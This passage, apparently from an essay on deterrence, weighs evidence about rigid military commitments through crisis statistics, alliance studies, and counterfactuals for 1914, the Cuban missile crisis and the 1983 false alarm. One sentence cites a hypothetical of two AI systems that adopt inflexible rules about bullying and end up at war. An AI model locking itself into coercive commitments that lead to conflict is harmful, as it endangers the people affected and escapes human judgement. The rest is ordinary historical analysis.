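If Fearon is right, each correlation on the right of the table should have the opposite sign to the one on its left. Three of the four do (trade is the exception), but the right-hand correlations are all weak. With 58 cases, a correlation would have to be larger than about 0.26, in either direction, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence on alliances is somewhat stronger than it looks in the table, because Fearon found a significant negative effect in a model that also accounted for other factors.

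Another pattern is much clearer: when a minor power made the challenge and a great power defended, the defender's threat succeeded in 18 of 20 crises, compared with 16 of the other 38 (42%). Fearon suggests that minor powers knew the balance of forces all along, challenged great powers only where the great power might not care, and withdrew when it turned out to care. He thinks this is more likely than the obvious explanation, that minor powers are afraid of great ones, because that would require a minor power to overlook its opponent's strength when it makes a challenge and then notice it a few weeks later.

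In crises after 1945, threats by defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 cases, compared with 2 of 9 for defenders without them. Yet Fearon found at most two cases in which a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to back off. He attributes the high success rate to the fact that rivals seldom challenged nuclear powers over anything vital, so the crises that did occur were mostly about distant places and were easier to settle. Only one of the 15 nuclear defenders bordered the state it was protecting, compared with five of the nine others.

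Huth recorded whether each defender's diplomacy during the crisis was bullying, conciliatory or "firm-but-flexible". In a statistical model that Fearon reports, a firm-but-flexible approach multiplied the odds of success by about six, with other factors held constant. The estimate is very rough because there are so few cases, and its 95% interval runs from barely above 1 to about 38. The result also concerns how governments behaved after a challenge, which may differ from what they had committed themselves to beforehand. Still, it suggests that some flexibility helps once a crisis has begun, even if a reputation for firmness helped to prevent other crises.

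### An example with invented numbers

Imagine a hundred commitments, each to defend a different territory. Fifty are firm and fifty are loose, and the territories are equally attractive to rivals. Rivals challenge 5 of the firm commitments, and 4 of those challenges end in war. They challenge 30 of the loose ones, and 6 of those challenges end in war.

| | Firm | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 50 | 50 |
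| Challenges | 5 | 30 |
| Wars | 4 | 6 |
| Wars as a share of challenges | 80% | 20% |
| Wars as a share of commitments | 8% | 12% |

A historian who studies all 35 crises and makes no mistake about any of them will find that firm commitments led to war four times as often as loose ones. But a government choosing between the two policies needs the bottom row, where firm commitments lead to war less often. The historian cannot calculate that row, because 65 of the commitments never produced a crisis for her to study.

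Starting from the ten wars doesn't help either, because a list of wars doesn't show how many firm commitments there were in total.

The reversal between the two rows depends on how often rivals challenge each kind of commitment. If the war rates per challenge stay at 80% for firm commitments and 20% for loose ones, the firm ones lead to fewer wars only when rivals challenge them less than a quarter as often as the loose ones. Here rivals challenge them a sixth as often. With 8 challenges to the firm commitments instead of 5, we would expect 6.4 wars, and the loose policy would be slightly safer.

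The table also counts all wars equally. If the wars that followed firm commitments were on average more than one and a half times as destructive as the others, the firm policy would do more damage overall despite its lower war rate. That could easily happen if firm commitments pull in more countries or make the fighting harder to stop.

### When the objection fails

The selection argument shows that crises can give a misleading impression of firm commitments. But it cannot show that unseen successes exist in any particular case, and they might not exist for several reasons.

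A commitment that was never challenged may not have deterred anyone, since some borders are quiet because nobody wants to cross them. Suppose that 40 of the 50 firm commitments in the example protected places that no rival wanted. The 4 wars would then have come from only 10 contested commitments, a rate of 40%. If rivals wanted every territory behind the loose commitments, the loose rate would stay at 12%, and the firm policy would look far worse. But if governments commit themselves most firmly where the danger is greatest, the comparison will make firm commitments look worse than they are.

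To tell whether a commitment prevented a crisis, a researcher would need to know what the rival would have done without it. Minutes of a meeting might show that ministers considered an attack but dropped the idea because of a treaty. Such records are rare. Leaders may never discuss an attack they think is hopeless, and if they do, they have little reason to publicize the discussion.

Challengers may also misjudge how firm a commitment is. Fearon's model lets them be uncertain about the defender but assumes they weigh the chances correctly. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. States that started wars won 73% of them in the nineteenth century but only 33% after 1945, and Lindley takes the fall as a sign that leaders were miscalculating more. The inference is not certain, because a desperate government may attack knowing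 it will probably lose. But if misjudgement is common, some challengers who run into firm commitments are opportunists who would gladly have backed down or settled. A defender who cannot adjust may then have to fight a war that neither side wanted.

In the extreme case, the challenger does not know about the commitment. Kokotajlo's two AI systems adopt their rules about bullying years before they meet. Neither rule can influence which rule the other system adopts, so the rules produce a war without deterring anything.

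Secrecy matters a great deal in the historical cases people cite. The American threat of massive retaliation was public and may have prevented many crises. But the details of SIOP-62 were secret, and if Soviet leaders did not know how rigid the plan was, its rigidity cannot have restrained them. A flexible plan behind the same public threat would have deterred them just as well.

Kaysen noted that the planners feared Moscow would find out about any flexibility. That fear justified a rigid plan only if Soviet leaders were likely to learn of a change and to take the American threat less seriously as a result. Similar doubts apply to the German war plan of 1914, whose details the general staff also kept secret. The selection argument is a much stronger defense of a published treaty than of a secret timetable.

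### Counts of preemptive wars

Larger datasets might show whether the famous crises are typical. One well-known count is of preemptive wars, in which a state attacks because it believes its opponent is about to attack first. Rigid war plans are supposed to make such wars more likely, because waiting is dangerous for a state whose plan depends on speed.

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter (1995) examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that broke out mainly because the attacker feared it was about to be attacked: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours in 1967. Reiter thought such wars are rare partly because a state that strikes first risks losing the support of other countries.

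Reiter's count is evidence against the idea that fear of a first strike often turns a tense situation into a war, but it is weaker evidence about how dangerous that fear is when it arises. Reiter calculated preemptive wars as a share of all wars. Estimating the danger would require calculating them as a share of the confrontations in which each side feared that the other would strike first, including those that ended peacefully. His rule also leaves out wars in which fear of attack was a secondary cause, and wars that rigid commitments caused in other ways. Nor does a low count mean that the losses were small, since one of his three cases was among the deadliest wars in history.

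Lindley's figure is much higher. He examined 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties, and concluded that between 19% and 33% were preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. A state starts a preventive war because it expects a later conflict on worse terms, even though no attack is imminent. Lindley counted both kinds together because his databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble.

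When a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, he also assumed that the attacker was trying to forestall a threat. This meant he didn't have to rely on what governments say about their own wars. According to an essay for the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, attackers always call their attacks preventive or preemptive, while the victims call them aggression. But Lindley's rule depends on earlier researchers having correctly judged which state wanted change, and it would miss a dissatisfied state that attacked out of fear.

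Lindley found that the states that started preemptive or preventive wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation. This fits Fearon's picture of determined challengers. Governments in that position had already accepted terrible odds, and one more warning would probably not have stopped them.

Neither count says how often rigid commitments kept the peace. Both start from wars, so every successful act of deterrence is missing from them.

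### Studies of alliances

Research on defence pacts comes closer to the evidence needed because it includes years without a crisis. These treaties oblige members to help one another if any of them is attacked. Researchers can compare states that have such allies with states that do not.

Brett Ashley Leeds studied pairs of states between 1816 and 1944 in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003). For each pair in each year, she recorded whether one state had started a militarized dispute by threatening, displaying or using force against the other, and what each side's allies had promised to do. A state was less likely to become the target of a dispute if it had an ally that had promised to defend it. Disputes were more likely if the potential challenger had an ally that had promised to join in an attack or to stay neutral.

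This is evidence of general deterrence, and it contrasts with Fearon's finding that alliances are associated with deterrence failure once a crisis is under way. The two findings are compatible because a pact can prevent most challenges and still often fail to make the few remaining challengers back down.

Later work suggests that the choice of ally matters. Jesse Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu studied alliances and disputes from 1816 to 2000. According to Rice University's press release on their study, *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015), deterrence depended on the allies' strength and foreign-policy positions. That is roughly what one would expect if challengers considered whether the allies could help and whether they would want to.

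Other researchers dispute the basic result. In *Do Alliances Really Deter*, Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015) used ten-year observations, recorded whether an alliance was formed in the fifth year, and compared how often conflict occurred before and after it. They found that defensive alliances did not prevent conflict and could provoke it. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* concluded from this that governments should judge alliances by their other benefits.

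Governments choose their alliances, which complicates both designs. Leeds compared states that had allies with states that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a country that nobody wants to attack may find it easier to get allies, and the pact will then seem to have kept it safe. Kenwick and colleagues compared the same states before and after they formed alliances, which removes many of these differences. But states often look for allies because they expect trouble, and if the trouble then arrives, the alliance will seem to have caused it.

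Leeds and Johnson, in *Theory, data, and deterrence* (2017), replied that the deterrent effect of defence pacts holds under many of the changes Kenwick and colleagues made to the research design. James Morrow then argued in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* (2017) that both teams had included cases that do not help settle the question. He used a formal model to decide which cases to keep and reanalysed both datasets. Alliances seemed to provoke conflict only when the two sides had no recent history of conflict or alliances, and to deter it when they did. Morrow calls this evidence only suggestive. If it holds up, it would favour deterrence between established rivals such as the Cold War superpowers and be a warning about new alliances between states that had not been quarrelling.

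These studies still omit some of what a commitment can achieve. A strong ally may spare a state from making a quiet concession, for instance, but the data would show no dispute with or without the ally. The studies also compare states with and without defence pacts, whereas the worry about 1914 and SIOP-62 concerns rigid commitments. A pact can oblige its members to help without fixing how, when or with what forces, so evidence that treaties deter is only weak evidence in favour of rigidity.

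### Data on international crises

The International Crisis Behavior project, which Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded in 1975, has collected information on roughly 500 crises that have occurred since the end of the First World War. A case qualifies if a state's leaders see a threat to basic values, believe they have limited time to respond, and think military hostilities have become more likely. The project starts too late to cover July 1914, but it includes the Cuban missile crisis and hundreds of confrontations that few people remember.

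This makes the collection useful for checking whether the famous crises resemble the others. In *Introducing the ICBe Dataset*, Rex Douglass and colleagues (2022) turned the project's written accounts into sequences of moves, such as threats, troop movements and withdrawals. Researchers can use these sequences to study which side moved first and how the other responded, but not to estimate how often commitments prevent a crisis. When a rival never makes a challenge, normally nobody has reason to feel threatened, so the case isn't in the collection.

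*Near Crises in World Politics* (2021), by Evgeniia Iakhnis and Patrick James, collects confrontations that resemble the project's crises except that leaders did not come to expect fighting. This adds disputes that ended early, some perhaps because one side's commitment was convincing. It still leaves out cases in which a rival saw a treaty, considered the likely response and never made a demand.

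## What would have happened otherwise in 1914 and 1962

To judge whether the war plans of 1914 caused the First World War, a historian has to ask what would have happened if the plans had been different. Counting wars and alliances cannot show this. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who cannot run experiments can test a causal claim only by comparing actual cases or by imagining the same case without the supposed cause. Comparison is of limited help with the First World War, which broke out only once. Fearon lists 22 causes that scholars had proposed for it, including nationalism, population growth and the personalities of leaders.

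Many historians distrust speculation about what would have happened otherwise. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1954 that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen, but in 1969 he blamed the First World War on railway timetables. That explanation assumes that war would have been less likely with different timetables.

### Tests for imagined history

Historians can hardly avoid speculating about what would have happened otherwise, so political scientists have tried to set standards for doing it. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposed an influential set of rules, and *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy, 2015) revised and extended them.

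A claim about what would have happened otherwise should make clear both the imagined change and its result. Both are vague in the common claim that there would have been no world war if Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, had survived his visit to Sarajevo in June 1914. Levy points out that Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to a shot that missed him and killed his wife than to a day without any attack. "No war" could mean no war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, no world war that summer, or no world war for several years.

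A counterfactual should change something small and easy to imagine. The archduke's survival is such a change, because the plot nearly failed and had been more likely to fail than to succeed. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is too large a change, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed a great deal else.

Small changes are also more likely to meet a condition that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. A historian relies on other facts about the period to work out what would have followed from a change, and those facts must still hold after the change. Fearon thinks it matters whether the change would have caused other changes that also affected the outcome, but not whether it could really have happened. He expects changes to specific decisions to pass this test more often than sweeping changes, such as a Europe without nationalism.

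Each step between the change and the result also needs support from known facts or from a pattern that holds elsewhere. A long series of steps can be unlikely even if every step seems likely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all five is only 33%.

Finally, the same outcome might have happened in another way. Richard Ned Lebow thinks the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination, but the historian Paul Schroeder thinks too many things would have had to change for Europe to avoid it. Levy notes that a change can be easy to imagine and still make no difference to the outcome.

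These rules cannot prove what would have happened, but they make it harder to pick the speculation that suits one's theory. Asking what else might have happened also helps people resist hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was likely all along because they know it happened.

### Flexible war plans in 1914

The best-known case against the war plans is Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969). He argued that the statesmen of 1914 were bluffing and threatening as they had in earlier crises, and that the general staffs' plans turned their threats into a war.

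Some of the details support him. Russia first tried to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, but its generals objected that a partial mobilization would disrupt any later general one. On 30 July the Tsar ordered general mobilization. Germany's plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. It required German troops to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days of mobilizing, while other armies could assemble behind their own borders and wait, at least for a while.

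On 23 July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant, Kurt Riezler, that if Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it would have to strike immediately to have any chance of winning. A week later he withdrew a request for Austrian restraint. In a draft telegram that Fearon cites in his article on selection effects, Bethmann explained that, according to the general staff, military preparations by Germany's neighbours would force it to decide quickly.

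On the evening of 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II had just signed the mobilization order when a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, his ambassador in London. It suggested that Britain would stay neutral and keep France neutral too if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east instead. By his own later account, Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men and that the result would be an armed mob without supplies. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, who had led the general staff to victory over Austria and France, would have given him a different answer. Later that night, word came from London that there had been a misunderstanding, and the Kaiser let Moltke carry on with the original plan.

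In two articles published in 1984, Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder looked for a deeper cause. They argued that a "cult of the offensive" had convinced Europe's leaders that attackers had a great advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and trenches favoured the defender. Snyder largely blamed military organizations, which tend to prefer offensive plans. Van Evera imagined a July 1914 in which leaders understood how strong the defence was. They would have felt less need to mobilize first and would have had time to correct mistakes. Armies that did mobilize might have manned their own trenches instead of crossing borders. He concluded that the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia would probably have been a minor disturbance that Europe soon forgot.

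The clarity test is hard to meet here because "flexible plans" could mean several things. The smallest change would be to give Moltke a usable plan for fighting Russia alone. This is easy to imagine, since the general staff had kept such a plan up to date until 1913. After the war, Hermann von Staabs, who had run the staff's railway section, published a book arguing that he could have sent four of the seven armies meant for the west to the Russian front by mid-August.

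A German plan to attack only Russia would probably not have kept the peace. Germany declared war on Russia the same evening the Kaiser argued with Moltke, and France had promised to fight Germany if Germany attacked Russia. Germany might have spared Belgium, and Britain might have stayed out for a time. That could have made the war much smaller, but it would still have been a war between great powers.

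Van Evera's change, removing the cult of the offensive, is far larger and harder to isolate. Scott Sagan objected in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the great powers had offensive plans partly because they had allies to protect. France needed Russia to threaten Germany from the east, and Austria-Hungary needed Germany to threaten Russia. If every army had planned only to defend its own borders, an aggressor could have attacked one ally while the other stayed on the defensive. Fearon treats this as an objection about cotenability. Without the cult of the offensive, governments would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war.

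Sagan's objection is strong against the idea that purely defensive plans would have made Europe safe, but weaker against a modest change, such as a German plan that let the army mobilize and then wait for a week. Even that would have required a different strategy, because each day of waiting gave Russia more time to prepare and made a quick victory over France less useful. Such a strategy was conceivable, since the elder Moltke had worked on one decades earlier, with a defensive stand in the west, but his successors had abandoned it long before the crisis.

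Marc Trachtenberg disputes another assumption behind the claim that timetables led to war, that the plans took statesmen by surprise. In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), he argues that political leaders understood very well that general mobilization would lead to war and that they kept control of the decision. When France and Russia were negotiating their alliance in 1892, a French general told the Tsar that to mobilize was to declare war, and the Tsar agreed. Bethmann's remark to Riezler confirms that the German plan left little time for diplomacy, but it also shows that Bethmann knew this on the day Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, and he went ahead anyway.

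Other historians think the plans mattered less than what German leaders wanted. Fritz Fischer, whose *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961) caused a bitter dispute in West Germany, argued that they had sought to expand German power and had knowingly risked a great war to do it. Keir Lieber went further in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007). He argued that German leaders wanted to dominate the continent and expected a long and bloody struggle, so they did not go to war under the illusion that an offensive would win it quickly. If he is right, German leaders with more flexible plans could have started the war differently but would have had no more reason to avoid it.

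To decide whether rigid plans or German ambitions mattered more, we have to imagine at least two cases, as Fearon explains. In one, Germany has flexible plans and the same ambitions. In the other, it has the same rigid plans but is content with its position. Taylor's thesis implies that war would have been much less likely in the first case than in the second, and Fischer's implies the reverse. Neither thesis fits Bethmann perfectly, since he seems to have hoped for an easy victory in the Balkans while accepting a serious risk of something much worse. The evidence makes it fairly likely that rigid plans sped up the crisis and widened the war. The claim that flexible plans would have prevented the war depends on a view of German aims that many historians reject.

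### A British warning that came late

Many historians draw the opposite lesson from the same weeks. They think that Britain committed itself too late and that Germany might have held back if Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had warned it earlier and more firmly.

Their argument depends on what Bethmann expected. Soon after Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in early July, he told Riezler that he saw three possible outcomes. A war confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia would strengthen Germany's ally. He thought Germany had a reasonable chance of winning a continental war against Russia and France. A world war that also involved Britain might well be disastrous. According to Fearon, who relies on a historian's summary of Riezler's diary, Bethmann thought the local and continental wars were about equally likely and the world war less likely.

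These judgements set rough limits on the probabilities. If the local and continental wars each have a probability of *x*, the world war has a probability of 1 − 2*x*. Because this is smaller than *x*, *x* must be more than one third, and it cannot be more than one half. Bethmann therefore put the chance that Russia would fight, 1 − *x*, between 50% and 67%. He also thought that if Russia did fight, Britain was more likely to stay out than to join in.

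A warning might have mattered because only Britain's entry made a tolerable risk terrible. The values and percentages in the table below are invented, but they match Bethmann's ranking before the warning. Restraint is set at 0, and the warning raises the chance that Britain would join a war with Russia from one third to one half.

| Outcome | Value to Germany | Chance before the warning | Chance after the warning |
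|---|---|---|---|
| Local war | +5 | 40% | 40% |
| Continental war | +1 | 40% | 30% |
| World war | −10 | 20% | 30% |
| Average value of the gamble | | +0.4 | −0.7 |

After the warning, Bethmann still thinks Britain is as likely to stay out as to fight, but the gamble is no longer worth taking. Fearon makes the same point without numbers, arguing that a warning German leaders only half believed might have been enough to deter them. They had good reason to suspect a bluff, because Britain would gain from looking resolute whether or not it meant to fight, and because its government was preoccupied with the danger of civil war in Ireland.

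Grey's actions fit this account reasonably well. Between 25 and 28 July he made several remarks that Berlin largely discounted. On 29 July he told Lichnowsky that if France became involved, Britain could not stand aside for long. The report reached Berlin that night, and Bethmann soon cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. By then Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia, and Bethmann gave up when he learned more about Russia's mobilization. Trachtenberg thinks news of Russia's partial mobilization prompted the cables more than Grey's warning did. Fearon finds more support for the usual view, which emphasizes Grey's warning, but the two reports arrived so close together that it is hard to separate their effects.

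How small a change it would have been for Grey to speak a few days earlier depends on what he would have said. He could not promise to fight without the Cabinet's approval, and the Cabinet was badly divided. As late as 1 August he told the French ambassador that France must make its decision without counting on British help, and around the same time he was discussing possible terms for neutrality with Lichnowsky. Two ministers resigned when the Cabinet finally chose war, even though the threat to Belgium had persuaded most of their colleagues. A binding promise in mid-July would have required a different Cabinet, and perhaps a different public. Giving the warning of 29 July on the 25th or 26th would have required much less, and Bethmann would have received it before Austria-Hungary declared war.

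An earlier warning might also have affected France and Russia, because Grey worried that a promise of support would encourage them to take more risks. If the chance that Russia would fight had risen from 60% to 70%, Bethmann's gamble would have been even less attractive, but a general war would have been more likely if he had taken it anyway. If Lieber is right about German aims, Berlin might have gone ahead whatever Grey said. Moltke already expected British troops to fight beside the French.

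Riezler's diary is also weak evidence for exact claims. The entries for July 1914 survive on loose sheets, and historians have argued since the 1980s over whether he rewrote them later. Still, the case for an earlier warning requires a smaller change to history than the case for a Europe without offensive plans, and fewer assumptions about how everyone else would have behaved.

The two lessons can both be true. Germany's war plan may have been too rigid and Britain's promise to fight too vague. Van Evera himself thought that Britain could have warned Germany more easily if the cult of the offensive had not existed.

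### Air strike or blockade in 1962

President Kennedy had limited his choices before the Cuban missile crisis began by publicly warning the Soviet Union in September 1962 against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. The warning came too late to deter Khrushchev, who had approved the deployment in the spring and already had missiles at sea. On 16 October, the first day of the crisis, Kennedy told his advisers that perhaps he should have said the month before that the United States did not care. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would now increase the risks.

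Over the next few days President Kennedy chose between a naval blockade and an air strike on the missile sites. He could not have taken back a strike, though it was not a commitment in the way a promise is. With a blockade he could wait and still order a strike later. Thomas Blanton's survey of the evidence, written for the Cold War International History Project, describes notes that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, took at a White House meeting on 21 October. General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the Air Force's tactical aircraft, explained how hundreds of sorties would hit Cuba on the first day. He was sure the attack would succeed but admitted it would probably not destroy every known missile. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, opposed a surprise attack because it resembled Pearl Harbor and because the unpredictable Soviet response could lead to general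 nuclear war.

The claim that an air strike would have led to the use of nuclear weapons starts from one clear and very small change to the events of October 1962. Many of Kennedy's advisers had recommended a strike, and at that same meeting he told the military to be ready to carry one out from the following morning. It is harder to work out what would have happened after a strike.

Kennedy and his advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range weapons meant for the battlefield. The Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov revealed this at a conference in Havana in 1992, and McNamara interrupted the interpreter to check that he had heard correctly. Some scholars doubted the story, but documents later showed that there had been even more of these weapons than Gribkov had said. Historians now usually put the number at just under a hundred warheads, most of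 them for coastal cruise missiles. The Americans had only a hint of this during the crisis. On 26 October, four days after Kennedy announced the blockade, CIA director John McCone showed him a photograph of a rocket launcher and suggested that it might be there to fire nuclear weapons at troops.

Most of these weapons were intended against an invasion force, so an air strike alone would have given Soviet commanders less reason to use them. But American planners expected that an invasion might follow within about a week. A strike could therefore have led to an invasion, and the invasion to a Soviet nuclear attack on the landing force. McNamara, who was appalled by the news in Havana, said the United States would inevitably have responded in kind.

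The weakest step in the argument is whether anyone in Cuba would have fired a nuclear weapon. Soon after Kennedy's speech of 22 October, Khrushchev instructed his commanders there not to use nuclear weapons without direct orders from Moscow. That makes nuclear use less likely if the US had struck late in the crisis. But an attack on the morning of the 22nd would have come before Khrushchev sent the order. It is less certain what the commander could have done on his own authority before then. In September the Soviet defence ministry had drafted an instruction that would have let him use some short-range weapons if an invasion cut him off from Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it.

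Commanders also do not always obey orders. Sherwin, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Revisited*, recounts that on 27 October a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Kennedy to bomb the missile site responsible, but he held back because he feared starting a wider war. The incident shows that a local commander under pressure might act alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether he would have used a nuclear weapon, which is a far graver step than firing an ordinary missile at an aircraft.

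Nuclear war could also have started in ways that did not depend on the commander in Cuba. Former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who favoured a strike, described one. In Theodore Sorensen's account, which the Cold War International History Project reprints, Acheson predicted that the Soviet Union would respond by destroying American missiles in Turkey, and that the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would happen next, he said he hoped that cooler heads would prevail.

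A missile in Cuba that survived the first attack might also have been launched at an American city. Blanton takes Sweeney's warning to mean that this could well have happened. It was probably less likely than Blanton suggests, at least in the first hours of an early strike, because Soviet troops still stored the missiles' warheads some distance from the launch sites.

Several routes to nuclear use can each be unlikely and still add up to an alarming risk, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that after a strike there was a 60% chance of invasion, and a 30% chance that some Soviet unit would then use a nuclear weapon, giving that route a probability of 18%. Suppose also that Acheson's sequence, carried one step further into nuclear war, had a probability of 6%. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to nuclear use is 1 − (0.82 × 0.94), or about 23%.

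Even this figure would overstate the risk added by choosing a strike, because the blockade was dangerous too. It brought American ships into contact with Soviet submarines, one of which, B-59, reportedly came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. If a strike carried a risk of about 23% and the blockade 10%, choosing the strike would have added about 13 percentage points. A strike would not have removed the danger from the submarines. According to Blanton, each carried a nuclear torpedo and had orders to use it if war broke out.

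The Soviet evidence makes it likely that an early air strike would have been more dangerous than the blockade, but not that it would have led to nuclear war. Khrushchev was looking for a way out soon after Kennedy's speech, and he might have looked harder after an attack. But he might also have felt unable to give way once American bombs had killed Soviet soldiers.

### What the archives settle

Documents have settled several questions about October 1962 that people once answered by guessing. The tactical weapons were in Cuba, and Khrushchev ordered his commanders not to use nuclear weapons on their own authority. The records also show that he turned back ships that were still on their way and that he and Kennedy both wanted to avoid a fight.

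A document can sometimes narrow down a counterfactual, such as what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had not accepted his terms on 28 October. In a 1987 letter, former Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that Kennedy had prepared a fallback the evening before. At a signal from Washington, a former United Nations official would have encouraged the UN secretary-general to propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, which Kennedy could then have accepted. This suggests that Kennedy would have made a further concession before going to war. However, Rusk was writing 25 years after the crisis, and the editors of Kennedy's secret recordings doubt parts of his account.

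Much of the record is still missing. The archives of the KGB, Soviet military intelligence and the Soviet General Staff remain almost entirely closed. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the tapes of their meetings destroyed, and only 31 pages of notes from the crisis survive. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, said a flood had damaged his foreign ministry's files.

If the General Staff opened its files, historians might learn what standing orders Soviet units had on 22 October and how quickly they could have fetched their warheads. That would strengthen or weaken particular links in the chain. But the Americans never landed, so no archive records what a Soviet officer would have done if they had, and the officer himself may not have known.

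Statements of intent are similarly limited as evidence of what would have happened. On 26 October Castro dictated a letter urging Khrushchev to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it. The letter is good evidence of what Castro wanted, but he did not control the missiles. Sherwin thinks the letter alarmed Khrushchev, who saw that he might not be able to control what the Cubans did, so it may have made a settlement more likely.

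### Kennedy and *The Guns of August*

Kennedy had thought about 1914 before the Cuban missile crisis. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of the outbreak and first month of the First World War, appeared early in 1962. It describes the Kaiser's argument with Moltke and portrays leaders whose plans and misjudgements led them into catastrophe. Kennedy recommended it to his aides and wanted military officers to read it. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, the president talks about the miscalculations of 1914 and says he does not intend to follow a course that would let someone write a similar book called *The Missiles of October*.

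The memoir is not fully reliable. Sorensen edited it, and it was published in 1969, after its author's death. According to Blanton, Sorensen admitted twenty years later that he had removed a very explicit reference to the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey. But other people also remembered Kennedy's enthusiasm for Tuchman's book, so there is little doubt that he was thinking about 1914.

It is harder to say whether the book changed what Kennedy did. Only a small change to history would have kept him from reading it, but he would still have heard Sweeney admit that some missiles might survive and his brother warn of general nuclear war. Those reasons may have been enough for him to choose a blockade. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, also used history to argue against a blockade, telling Kennedy on 19 October that it would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at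 Munich. Kennedy may have preferred the lesson of 1914 because he was already cautious.

If the book did influence Kennedy, the two crises are not independent cases, and comparing them may not show that rigid plans brought war in 1914 while flexibility preserved peace in 1962. Fearon warns that comparisons between actual cases go wrong when some unmeasured cause varies along with the one under study. Kennedy's fear of repeating 1914 could be such a cause. It may have led him to choose the more flexible option, and it may separately have made him willing to trade away the missiles in Turkey. In that case, both his fear and the flexibility of a blockade contributed to the peaceful ending.

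The lesson Kennedy took from Tuchman's account of 1914 was also open to dispute. Fischer's book, which took a much darker view of German aims, had come out in German in 1961 but was not translated into English until 1967. If Fischer was right, Germany's leaders did not stumble into war as Kennedy believed. His caution could still have been useful in Cuba, where the situation was closer to Tuchman's description than to Fischer's. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war, but each could have started one by misjudging the other. Since caution could have helped in Cuba even if Tuchman was wrong about 1914, the peaceful outcome does not make her account more likely to be true.

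## How close the nuclear near misses came

People who cite the Cuban missile crisis or the false alarms of the Cold War as warnings usually mean that the world came close to nuclear war. Such events, called near misses, are the main evidence about how a nuclear war might start, since none has occurred since 1945. But they count against rigid commitments only if war really was close and commitments contributed to the danger.

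### What "close" means

An event came close to disaster if the remaining safeguards would probably have failed too. The false alarm of September 1983 shows what affects that probability.

Shortly after midnight on the night of 25 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering another officer's shift at the control centre, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five. The system also could not pick up the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right.

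Many accounts credit Petrov with saving the world. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) point out in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the research institute Chatham House, that protocol required him to report the warning to his superiors at once. But they accept that someone higher up might also have judged it a false alarm. The historian Simon Miles (2020) adds in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement straight away, which would be odd if Soviet commanders had been expecting an attack.

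Suppose Petrov had reported the warning as genuine. If there was a 20% chance that his superiors would have believed it, and a 10% chance that the leaders would then have fired before anyone discovered the mistake, the chance of a launch was 2%. With chances of 2% and 5%, it was only 0.1%. These figures are invented, and nobody has the information to replace them with good ones. The second figure in each pair must also assume that the officers below the leaders already believed the warning. It could be quite high, because people in one chain of command share the same information and fears.

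The total danger from near misses depends on how likely each one was to end in nuclear war, as well as on how many there were. A hundred events that each had a one in 10,000 chance of ending in nuclear war are about as dangerous together as one event with a one in 100 chance. General Valery Yarynich, a Soviet expert on nuclear command, said that false alarms were frequent because the warning technology was unreliable. Frequent alarms raise the count, but officers also learn from them to distrust the equipment, so each alarm may be less dangerous than a rare one would be.

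### The Chatham House list

Lewis and colleagues described 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, using declassified documents, interviews, memoirs and earlier histories. They looked for cases in which somebody considered using nuclear weapons and misjudgement or misperception nearly led to their use. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves. For each case, they asked what had caused the incident and what had prevented nuclear use.

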